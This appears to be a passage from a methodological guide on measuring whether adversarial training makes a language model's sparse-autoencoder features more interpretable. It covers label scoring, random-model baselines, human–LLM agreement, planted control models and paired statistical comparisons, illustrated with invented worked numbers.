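*y* is 1 if the feature is active in passage *m* and 0 if not, *ŷ* is the prediction, and the bracket equals 1 when they match. For example, a hypothetical feature labelled "words about bad weather" might be tested on 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages.

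| Invented numbers | Predicted active | Predicted inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 50 passages where the feature is active | 40 | 10 |
| 50 passages where it is inactive | 5 | 45 |

The score is (40 + 45)/100, or 85%. The experimenter then repeats the test with shuffled labels, giving the scorer the same passages but another feature's description. Suppose the scorer now marks 9 of the active passages and 7 of the inactive ones as active, which gives (9 + 43)/100, or 52%. The correct label therefore raises accuracy by 33 points. If the shuffled label had scored 65%, something else about the passages would be helping the scorer, for example that the active ones are all prose and many of the others are computer code. Paulo and colleagues use a similar baseline in another score, which measures how much a description helps a language model predict the passage, compared with a fixed dummy description.

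Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive passages makes broad labels look better than they are. In the example, the scorer wrongly marks 10% of the inactive passages as active. If the feature is active in one of every 100 passages of ordinary text, then among 10,000 passages the scorer finds 80 of the 100 active ones and wrongly marks 990 others, so only about one in thirteen of its positive predictions is right. Using inactive passages that resemble active ones exposes this weakness. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people used each label to choose between a strongly activating text and one with a similar meaning that did not activate the feature. With labels from the best method, they chose correctly for 43.67 of 50 features on average, compared with 25 expected from guessing.

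Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens by showing the scorer passages with some tokens marked and asking whether the marks fit the label. Paulo and colleagues point out that a label can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection if it names the right word but misses the context, so the two scores together are more informative than either alone.

### Finding the intruder

A low label score can mean that the feature is obscure or that the labeller described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested features without labels. They showed a person five short passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked which was the intruder. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

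People found the intruder 65% of the time on 56 features from a language model with 135 million weights, and 78% of the time when the four passages activated the feature most strongly. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same task had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, although it usually rated features as less interpretable.

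The researchers were the human participants, and they saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature. With 15 sets, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 12 points. That is too large to rank individual features, but the average over several hundred features would be precise enough to compare two models.

### Scores from networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested label scores on models with random weights. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, keeping the trained token embeddings in one version and randomising them in another. They trained SAEs on each version, labelled 100 features per SAE with a language model, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing.

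The randomised models' features scored much like the trained models'. The gap was widest in the smallest models and narrowed with size, so scores may still separate trained from randomised models around the size of GPT-2 Small but hardly do around the size of Llama 2 7B. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

That control suggests an explanation. Text is already sparse before a network processes it, because any particular word is rare. Suppose the embeddings are *x = Dz*, where *z* lists which features are present and the columns of *D* are their directions. A random layer that multiplies by *W* gives *Wx = (WD)z*, which has the same sparse *z* but new directions. An SAE can recover *z*, and its features will respond to single words, which makes them easy to label. Heap and colleagues consider it equally possible that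 random layers make activations sparser, and do not settle which explanation is correct.

Some of the labels were poor. In one randomised model, a feature was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov", but its automatic label described common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives in various contexts.

A high average label score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned concepts. The same problem affects comparisons between a robust model and its control. If adversarial training replaced a model's abstract features with single-word ones, the average might rise while its features became less concept-like.

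Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained models from randomised ones. For each feature, they computed the share of its activity that falls on each token and took the entropy of those shares. A feature active only on "lat" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is divided equally among eight weather words has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but tended to stay low in randomised ones. Only the trained models had features that were both spread over many tokens and well described by their labels. The share of such features is a better statistic than the average score for comparing a robust model with its control.

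Heap's team does not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Their main score, fuzzing, is also weak, since van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found it unreliable under every change they made to the scoring procedure. But Heap and colleagues report similar results with detection, which van der Ben and colleagues found the steadiest of four scores.

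*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) randomised parts of the SAE while keeping the language model intact. In one version, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, labels for this SAE's features predicted activity with 88% accuracy, against 90% for an ordinary SAE. However, a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so this SAE still had plenty of room to learn. A stricter version froze the encoder, which fixed the pattern of inputs each feature responds to, and only about 30% of its features had label scores above 0.7. Label scores can thus distinguish a fully trained SAE from one with a frozen encoder, but a two-point gap between two SAEs is weak evidence that either has found better features.

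### Whether people agree with the automated scores

Language models now produce most label scores, so the scores' value depends on how well they match human judgement. The published comparisons with human judgement are small, and the level of agreement varies with the question asked.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement with the language model |
|---|---|---|
| *C²R* (2026) | Whether passages activate a feature, given its label (30 features, three people) | 97.3% of predictions; correlation of 0.74 between scores |
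| *From Input to Output* (2026) | Whether a feature's interpretation is plausible (40 features, two researchers) | 38 and 37 of 40 features |
| *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) | How interpretable a feature is, from 1 to 5 (100 features) | Mostly less than 2 points apart |
| *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) | Whether a candidate feature is valid (723 features, three psychologists) | The model accepted 103 of the 138 that people accepted |

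Language models and people agree most when predicting a feature's activity from its label, and less when judging whether the feature is meaningful. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, the language model accepted 286 features, and psychologists rejected almost two thirds of them. Letting a language model decide which features count as concepts would probably overstate their number in both the robust model and the control.

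*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) warns that human raters can be too confident about a feature that in fact responds to several things, and can miss abstract features that are hard to see in a list of examples. It also helps to have raters score complexity, so that an experimenter can check whether a gain in interpretability comes from simpler features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers described each feature and rated its interpretability and semantic complexity from 0 to 100. They gave random SAE features an average interpretability of 52.8, against 32.6 for random neurons.

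Scores for single features are noisy, whoever produces them. When Van der Ben and colleagues rescored the same features with different random draws of passages, stable differences between features accounted for only about 18% of the variance in detection scores for Pythia-160M and 7% for an 8-billion-weight model. The ten best features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. Averages varied much less, with Pythia's mean detection scores staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. This fits Chanin's finding that average scores for one SAE hardly change between runs. A comparison of two language models should therefore use averages over many features and the same text collection for both.

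### Tests that need no sparse autoencoder

A label test can miss features that the SAE fails to recover. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features appeared more often than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. BatchTopK, the design Elimadi used on GPT-2 Small, was one of the three. If adversarial training changed rare features, labels on such SAEs might not reveal it.

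One alternative compares distances in the model with human judgements of similarity. The experimenter shows people three sentences at a time, asks which is the odd one out, and checks whether the model's activations for the other two are the closest pair. If *A* is the share of triplets where the model matches people's choice and *C* is the share where people match one another, then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{A - 1/3}{C - 1/3}$$

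is 0 for guessing and 1 for a model that matches people as well as they match each other. In invented numbers, if people agree on 75% of triplets, a control that matches them on 52% scores 0.45 and a robust model that matches them on 58% scores 0.59.

People can judge similarity without naming anything, so comparing their judgments with distances between a model's activations can detect structure that has no label. But these distances depend mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, and in GPT-2 Small a handful of directions dominate. Adversarial training changes how variance is distributed across directions, so it could raise or lower the agreement between people and the model without changing any concept. Subtracting the average activation and dividing each direction by its spread reduces this problem, and the experimenter should report the result with and without that correction.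 The experimenter also needs a word-overlap baseline, since people and models may both group sentences that share words.

The test can also miss an important concept that changes activations only slightly. If the activations for two unrelated prompts are 40 units apart, and harmfulness shifts one of them by 1 unit at a right angle to the difference between them, the distance becomes 40.01. The model could therefore lose the concept entirely while its similarity score barely changed.

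The other alternative starts from a list of concepts that the experimenter fixes before looking at either model, such as 50 topics, professions, emotions and grammatical categories, each with labelled texts. The experimenter uses half of each concept's texts to compute a direction by subtracting averages, then scores the remaining texts along all 50 directions, after scaling each direction's scores to the same spread. The experimenter then counts how often a text scores highest on its own concept's direction, which would happen 2% of the time by guessing. Unlike the probes described earlier, which test whether a concept can be read at all, this test also penalises directions that mix related concepts, because a text about doctors must score higher on the "doctor" direction than on the "nurse" direction.

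Fixing the list in advance leaves one candidate per concept, which prevents the chance matches that Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated. They searched an SAE for the single feature that best predicted a concept such as a profession or a programming language. At one sparsity setting, a fully trained SAE and one with random, frozen decoder directions both reached an accuracy of 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match any concept by chance. However, the fixed-list test covers only concepts the experimenter thought of, so a robust model that kept all 50 and scrambled everything else would get the same score as its control.

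### Features without a name

Some features have a clear effect on what a model writes but no simple pattern in the text that activates them, so a test that uses labels to predict activation can miss their meaning. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. They therefore also intervene on features and score each label by whether the text the model then writes makes the label easier to guess. Their tests use 32-token passages, so they would also miss a feature that depends on something several pages earlier.

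Other features may have a pattern that people recognise but can't put into words. Paulo and Belrose argue that such features should count as interpretable if people can tell activating passages from others, and the intruder test allows for this. These features would not be concept-like under this text's definition, which requires a name, so the two scores should appear separately.

The hardest case is a real feature that matches no pattern people know, like the undiscovered chemical structure that Elhage and colleagues imagined in a protein model. It would score at chance on both the label test and the intruder test, as noise would. An experimenter can still tell it from noise by checking whether it reappears across SAE seeds and whether removing it changes the model's output. If adversarial training produced more features that pass both checks but fail the label test, the model would have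 a cleaner structure without being closer to human concepts. Specialist raters might recognize some of these features, since a chemist may see a pattern that a crowdworker can't.

### A blind comparison of a robust model and its control

No published study seems to have run any of these tests on an adversarially trained language model. The nearest experiment, Elimadi's on GPT-2 Small, used no labels or human ratings. Writing labels for all 73,728 features in Elimadi's six main SAEs would cost about $15, plus the cost of scoring, at the rate of $200 per million features given by Paulo and colleagues.

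Besides using matched SAEs, the comparison should match features by how often they are active. Suppose rare features score 85% and frequent ones 65% in both models. If 80% of the control model's features are rare but only 50% of the robust model's are, the averages are 81% and 75%. The robust model then looks less legible, although its features are just as clear at each frequency. Sorting features into frequency bands and drawing the same number from each band in each model removes this effect. The experimenter should report the difference in frequencies between the models as a separate finding.

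People who write or score feature labels should not know which model each feature comes from. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters saw features in random order, without being told the SAE, layer or position in the network, and answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" to whether each was interpretable. However, because of a debugging problem, they rated one group separately and knew where those features came from. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters each judged a feature from every one of 81 SAEs, so a strict rater affected all the SAE designs equally. They rated the designs as similarly interpretable.

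Raters may be able to tell which features come from a robust model. Its activations may be larger, for example, so the display should show each activation as a percentage of the feature's maximum instead of its raw value. Each feature should come with the same number of passages, drawn in the same way from the whole range of activation strengths. A different person or model should predict activity from the label alone, because the labeller can rely on memory of the examples.

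The pool should also contain features whose quality the experimenter already knows something about:

- **Features from a randomised copy of the model**, made as Heap and colleagues made theirs, set a floor. If they score as well as the control's features, the label score can't measure learned concepts at that layer, and the experimenter has to rely on token entropy and complexity ratings.
- **Repeated features**, which appear twice in the pool, show how consistent each rater is.
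- **Shuffled labels**, for both models, show how much of each score comes from the passages.

Before comparing the models, the experimenter can repeat the scoring with new draws of passages, as van der Ben and colleagues recommend. The number of features labelled limits how small a difference the test can detect. If feature scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the experimenter labels 200 features per model, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.5 points, so a gap below about 3 points could be chance. Variation between SAE seeds and between training runs of the language model adds uncertainty that labelling more features from the same two models does not reduce.

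## Reading the measurements together

Blind label scores are the most direct measure of whether people can understand a model's features, but they cover only the features that an SAE recovers. The other measurements are useful only if the experimenter works out beforehand how each would change under each possible outcome of adversarial training. The model could become harder to perturb, more concept-like, or both, or it could just become simpler because it lost features or skill.

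*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists ways that interpretability results go wrong. One is measuring something other than what the claim is about, such as showing that a probe can read a concept and concluding that the network computes it. The table gives the expected change in each measurement relative to the matched control.

| Measurement | Only harder to push | Only more concept-like | Both | Merely simpler | Separates the cases? |
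|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest push, raw norm | up | same | up | up or down | **No** |
| Smallest push, corrected for scale | up | same | up | up or down | Shows resistance only |
| Probe selectivity | same or up | up | up | up or down | Partly |
| Neurons or features a probe needs | same | down | down | down | **No** |
| SAE reconstruction error | same or down | same or down | same or down | down | **No** |
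| Features or circuit edges a task uses | up or down | same or down | up or down | down | **No** |
| Steering strength needed | up | same or down | up or down | up or down | **No** |
| Best steering result at any strength | same or up | up | up | same or down | Partly |
| Behaviour left after ablating the model's own direction | up | down | up or down | down | **No** |
| Agreement with people's similarity judgements | up or down | up | up or down | up or down | **No** |
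| Blind label score above shuffled labels | same | up | up | same or up | Yes, if features stay equally complex |
| Test on a fixed list of concepts | same | up | up | same or down | Yes, for the listed concepts |
| Ordinary skill | same | same | same | same or down | Shows lost skill only |

The raw norm fails because a model can lengthen its activations without changing anything else. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that networks whose hidden units had no upper limit responded to hidden-layer attacks by making their activations very large. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) warns of the same problem with word embeddings and normalises them to prevent it. Correcting for scale solves this problem, but the resulting norm still measures only distance. It can also rise in a model that is merely simpler, because an attacker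 has fewer overlapping features to exploit. It can fall in a less skilled model, because that model starts closer to changing its prediction.

A probe may need fewer neurons because a concept has gained its own neuron or because competing concepts have disappeared. SAE error falls whenever activations vary along fewer directions, whatever those directions represent. Adversarial training can increase or decrease the number of features a task uses, as Bereska and colleagues found in image networks. Circuits can shrink because the model is worse at the task, or because it tolerates wrong values on the edges outside the circuit.

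Resistance to perturbation raises the steering strength a model needs, and a cleaner direction lowers it, so a model that gained both may need the same strength as before. The same two effects compete in ablation. Ablation also sets the component along a direction to zero, but Yu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, harmless requests do not centre near zero along the refusal direction. If harmless requests averaged 5 on that direction and harmful ones 9, ablation would move a harmful request to 0, well past the harmless ones and possibly to a place that no real prompt reaches. Moving the request to 5 instead avoids this overshoot. Similarity judgements fail because distances between activations depend mostly on a few high-variance directions, which adversarial training can change on its own.

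Selectivity is useful only if accuracy on the real labels rises. Even then, the probe's direction may not control the model's output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a probe that perfectly separated real entities from invented ones, but its direction differed from the one that controlled the model's hallucinations. Similarly, in a vision-language model, *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) classes 19.87% of SAE features as easy for people to interpret but weak in their effect on the output, and 18.84% as both interpretable and effective. An experimenter who finds better labels therefore still has to test the labelled features by steering with them.

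### A worked verdict

Suppose an experimenter trains six pairs of models, each with a control and a robust model that start from the same checkpoint, and gets these averages (the numbers are invented).

| Measurement | Control | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest push ÷ typical distance between unrelated prompts | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probe accuracy on real labels | 92% | 92% |
| Probe accuracy on random labels | 70% | 70% |
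| Share of variance the SAE misses | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Blind label score above shuffled labels | 30 points | 30 points |

The robust model needs a relative push three times as long, so it is more resistant, provided the search for the smallest push worked equally well in both models. Selectivity is 22 points in both, and the labels predict activity equally well. The SAE error fell by 3%, but that could happen in every column of the first table, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. Adversarial training therefore made the model harder to push, with no sign that it made the model more concept-like. The four measurements do not rule out that the model also became simpler. To check this, the experimenter needs the skill tests and the list of concepts whose probes got worse.

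A change in the blind label score alone would overturn the conclusion about concepts. If the score rose from 30 to 38 points while raters judged the features equally complex, the model would have become more resistant to perturbation and its features easier to name. Steering with the newly nameable features would then show whether they also act as their names suggest.

No other single change in the table would do this. Selectivity could rise just because the random labels became harder to learn, which isn't evidence about concepts. If accuracy on the real labels rose to 97%, the concepts would be easier to read, but people would still name the features no better than before. A 10% drop in SAE error would be as ambiguous as a 3% drop. If the relative push fell back to 0.10, the experimenter would have to withdraw the claim of resistance, but the evidence on concepts would stay the same.

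An unchanged score is also weak evidence of no change if the measurement is imprecise. If the difference in label score between paired models has a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval from six pairs extends about 2.1 points either side of the mean difference, so a gain of 1 or 2 points could go unnoticed.

### The experiment in order

GPT-2 Small is the practical place to start because Elimadi has published a full training recipe for it. Before training, the experimenter writes down the predictions, one main attack strength, the behaviours and the concepts. Five harmless behaviours would be enough, such as completing a sentence with the right name or continuing in a formal tone. The concept list could have 50 entries, including rare ones, with 200 texts each, half for computing directions and half for testing them. Ten further concepts are used only to choose layers.

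The measured behaviours need room to both increase and decrease. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measuring faults from one research programme, each found in one or two of its four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing activations with those from a matched request changed refusal erratically, which made the method look broken. But the same replacement shifted the model's moral judgements consistently. The model already refused 83% to 100% of the requests, so refusal had little room to rise.

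The next step is deciding how many pairs to train. If the standard deviation between pairs is 2 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain takes about 6 pairs, a 2-point gain about 10, and a 1-point gain about 34. A small pilot can estimate the standard deviation. Reblitz-Richardson recommends this calculation before any large run because it sometimes shows that no feasible sample would be large enough.

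Each starting checkpoint then supplies the following arms:

| Arm | Training | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | None | The effect of any further training |
| Matched control | Same text in the same order, no attack | The effect of the text and training steps |
| Noise control | Random perturbations of the same norm | The effect of any disturbance |
| Robust models | Ten-step embedding attack at limits of 5%, 7.5% and 10% | The effect of the adversary at three strengths |
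| Rescaled control | None, but with longer activations | Whether the norms mislead |
| Concept-labelled model | As for the control, plus concept labels | Whether the tests can detect a gain in legibility |

This makes six training runs per starting checkpoint, or 36 for six checkpoints. If the budget allows, a LAT arm would show whether the results depend on where the adversary applies its perturbations.

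Starting from several checkpoints matters because it helps separate properties of the training procedure from quirks of one model. For this purpose, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 BERT models trained with different random starting weights and orders of training data. They mention another project that released ten GPT-2 models. The small ones among them could serve as starting checkpoints alongside the official one.

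Every model then has to pass entry tests. Elimadi required at least 90% accuracy on the names task for the control and 85% for each robust model, and checked that a weak attack and a strong one gave similar losses. The models should also have similar losses on ordinary text. Elimadi used separate portions of text for training the models, training the SAEs, testing robustness (100 million tokens) and testing the SAEs (10 million), which is also worth copying.

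The experimenter first finds the smallest push on 300 prompts per behaviour, trains the probes and runs the steering tests at all twelve layers, because these measurements need the least computing power. The experimenter then trains SAEs at layers 4, 8 and 11, with three seeds each. With six starting checkpoints for each of the control, the noise control, the main robust model and the concept-labelled model, this makes 216 SAEs, so an experimenter short of computing power could keep only layer 8. Raters then score labels for 200 features per model, matched by how often the features are active.

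If the experimenter picks a layer because its result looks strong, the same data will exaggerate the result. The ten extra concepts prevent this. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) used a similar split. The effect at its chosen layer was 0.400 on the 25 examples used to choose components and 0.364 on 55 others, so the choice had inflated the effect only slightly.

### Comparing models instead of prompts

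A precise measurement of two models can still be weak evidence about adversarial training. Elimadi compared the SAE errors of his control and robust models on 9,756 blocks of text and found a difference of 0.0323, with an uncertainty of 0.0007. That uncertainty describes how much the difference would vary with other text. He acknowledges that he did not measure how much it would vary between training runs.

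The pair should therefore be the unit of analysis. If *d* is the robust model's score minus its control's, and there are *n* pairs, the 95% interval for the average difference is

$$\bar d \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *t* is a constant, 2.57 for six pairs. Suppose the six label-score differences are 4, −1, 3, 0, 3 and 1 points. Their average is 1.7 and their standard deviation 2.0, so the interval runs from −0.4 to 3.7 and includes no change at all. If the experimenter instead pooled the 1,200 features from each kind of model and treated them as independent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 2.9. The pooled analysis would announce a gain that the six pairs don't establish.

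Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap accounts for chance variation in both training seeds and test examples. It repeatedly resamples both with replacement and recomputes the result each time. For paired models, it draws each control together with its robust partner. With as few as six pairs, the resulting interval tends to be too narrow, so the formula above is a useful check.

The comparison must also test the difference between the two models' effects. Suppose steering raises a behaviour by 5 points in the robust model, with an interval from 1 to 9, and by 4 points in the control, with an interval from −1 to 9. Only the robust model's effect is statistically significant, but the estimates differ by only 1 point. Reblitz-Richardson calls it a fallacy to compare effects by whether each clears its detection threshold, because this mistakes a difference in precision for a difference in kind.

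### Two planted checks

The rescaled control tests whether the measurements report resistance where there is none. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, give the recipe. The experimenter multiplies by a constant *g* everything that writes to the residual stream, meaning the embeddings and the output weights and biases of every attention and feed-forward block. If *X* is the residual stream entering a block and *F* is what the block adds, then

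$$gX + g\,F(\mathrm{Norm}(gX)) = g\,\big[X + F(\mathrm{Norm}(X))\big]$$

because normalisation removes the constant before the block reads the stream. The stream is *g* times as long at every layer, and the model's outputs are the same. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to score the next token, so the experimenter has to copy that matrix and rescale only the embedding copy.

With *g* = 3, the raw norm of the smallest push should triple and the raw squared SAE error should rise ninefold. The relative norm, probe selectivity, normalised SAE error and steering results should not change, apart from variation between SAE seeds. If any of them changes more than that, the experimenter has a fault to fix before looking at the robust models. One likely fault is that the search for the smallest push takes steps of the same raw length in both models.

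This check has to run in 32-bit arithmetic. *Gathered, Not Admitted* reports a related check on Qwen3.5-9B, with the stream doubled from layer 20 onwards. In 32-bit arithmetic, no output score changed by more than 0.000014, but in a 16-bit format the same construction drifted by about 3%, which is as large as the SAE difference in the worked case.

The concept-labelled model is a test for the opposite failure, where a measurement cannot detect a real gain in legibility. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B with neurons tied to labelled concepts, such as sport or business news. Identifying the concept from the most active neurons was at most one percentage point less accurate than using a model fine-tuned to classify it. Training took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a larger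 effort, Steerling-8B, which learned from labels on passages and later on single tokens. Training it to respond to steering improved every steering score and left its results on five ability benchmarks essentially unchanged.

For GPT-2 Small, the experimenter would add such labels to the control's training and leave out the adversary. Labelling 25 concepts would hardly affect an average over 200 features drawn from an SAE's 12,288, so the check needs either labels for thousands of concepts, which a language model can write, or a pool of features drawn from texts about the labelled concepts. Half of the 50 concepts on the fixed list should stay unlabelled. If the test results improve equally on both halves, something other than the labels caused the improvement.

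If the concept-labelled models score 8 points above their controls on blind labels, the test can detect a substantial gain, and the robust models' unchanged score in the worked case is evidence that they made no such gain. If the concept-labelled models score only 1 point above, the test is too weak to settle the question about concepts. Training more versions with weaker labelling would show the smallest gain the test can detect.

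Reblitz-Richardson describes a test that failed such a check. At one token in OLMo-3-7B, the test was meant to show whether a direction belonged to a group of directions for moral concepts. Known members of the group scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while 5% of random directions scored above 0.557, so a low score at that token could not show that a direction was outside the group. For causal interventions, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted known units and pathways in GPT-2 Small, so that the right answer was known before a method was tested.

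### Common wrong conclusions

An experimenter who steers both models with the same vector may conclude that the robust model resists steering, when in fact the vector fits the other model better. The sign of this mistake is that the models' ranking changes with the source of the vector, as Abbas and colleagues saw in Llama 2 7B.

A concept that has moved to another layer can look weakened or lost. If the probe's accuracy peaks at the same value in both models, but at layer 8 in the control and layer 6 in the robust model, the concept has moved, and comparing both models at layer 8 would show a loss. Reblitz-Richardson found a related error when comparing how differently Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3-7B each responded to added and removed harmful content. At layer 16, the two models' scores on a measure of this asymmetry differed by 1.03. Llama's decision was already settled before that layer, and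 at layer 12 the scores differed by only 0.26. Testing every model at many layers, as Abbas and colleagues did with ablation, guards against both errors.

A model may use fewer active features only because it does the task less well. A task score that falls along with the feature count, as on Elimadi's Greater-Than task, is a sign of this. Comparing the robust model with a control checkpoint that has the same task score would test this explanation. If the robust model still uses fewer features, weaker task performance doesn't explain the difference.

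Finally, an experimenter may attribute to the adversary a gain that also appears in the control. Suppose the blind label score is 24 points in the starting checkpoint, 30 in the control and 31 in the robust model. The robust model has gained 7 points over the starting checkpoint, but 6 of them came from the additional text and training steps. The sign of this mistake is that the control has moved away from the starting checkpoint in the same direction as the robust model.
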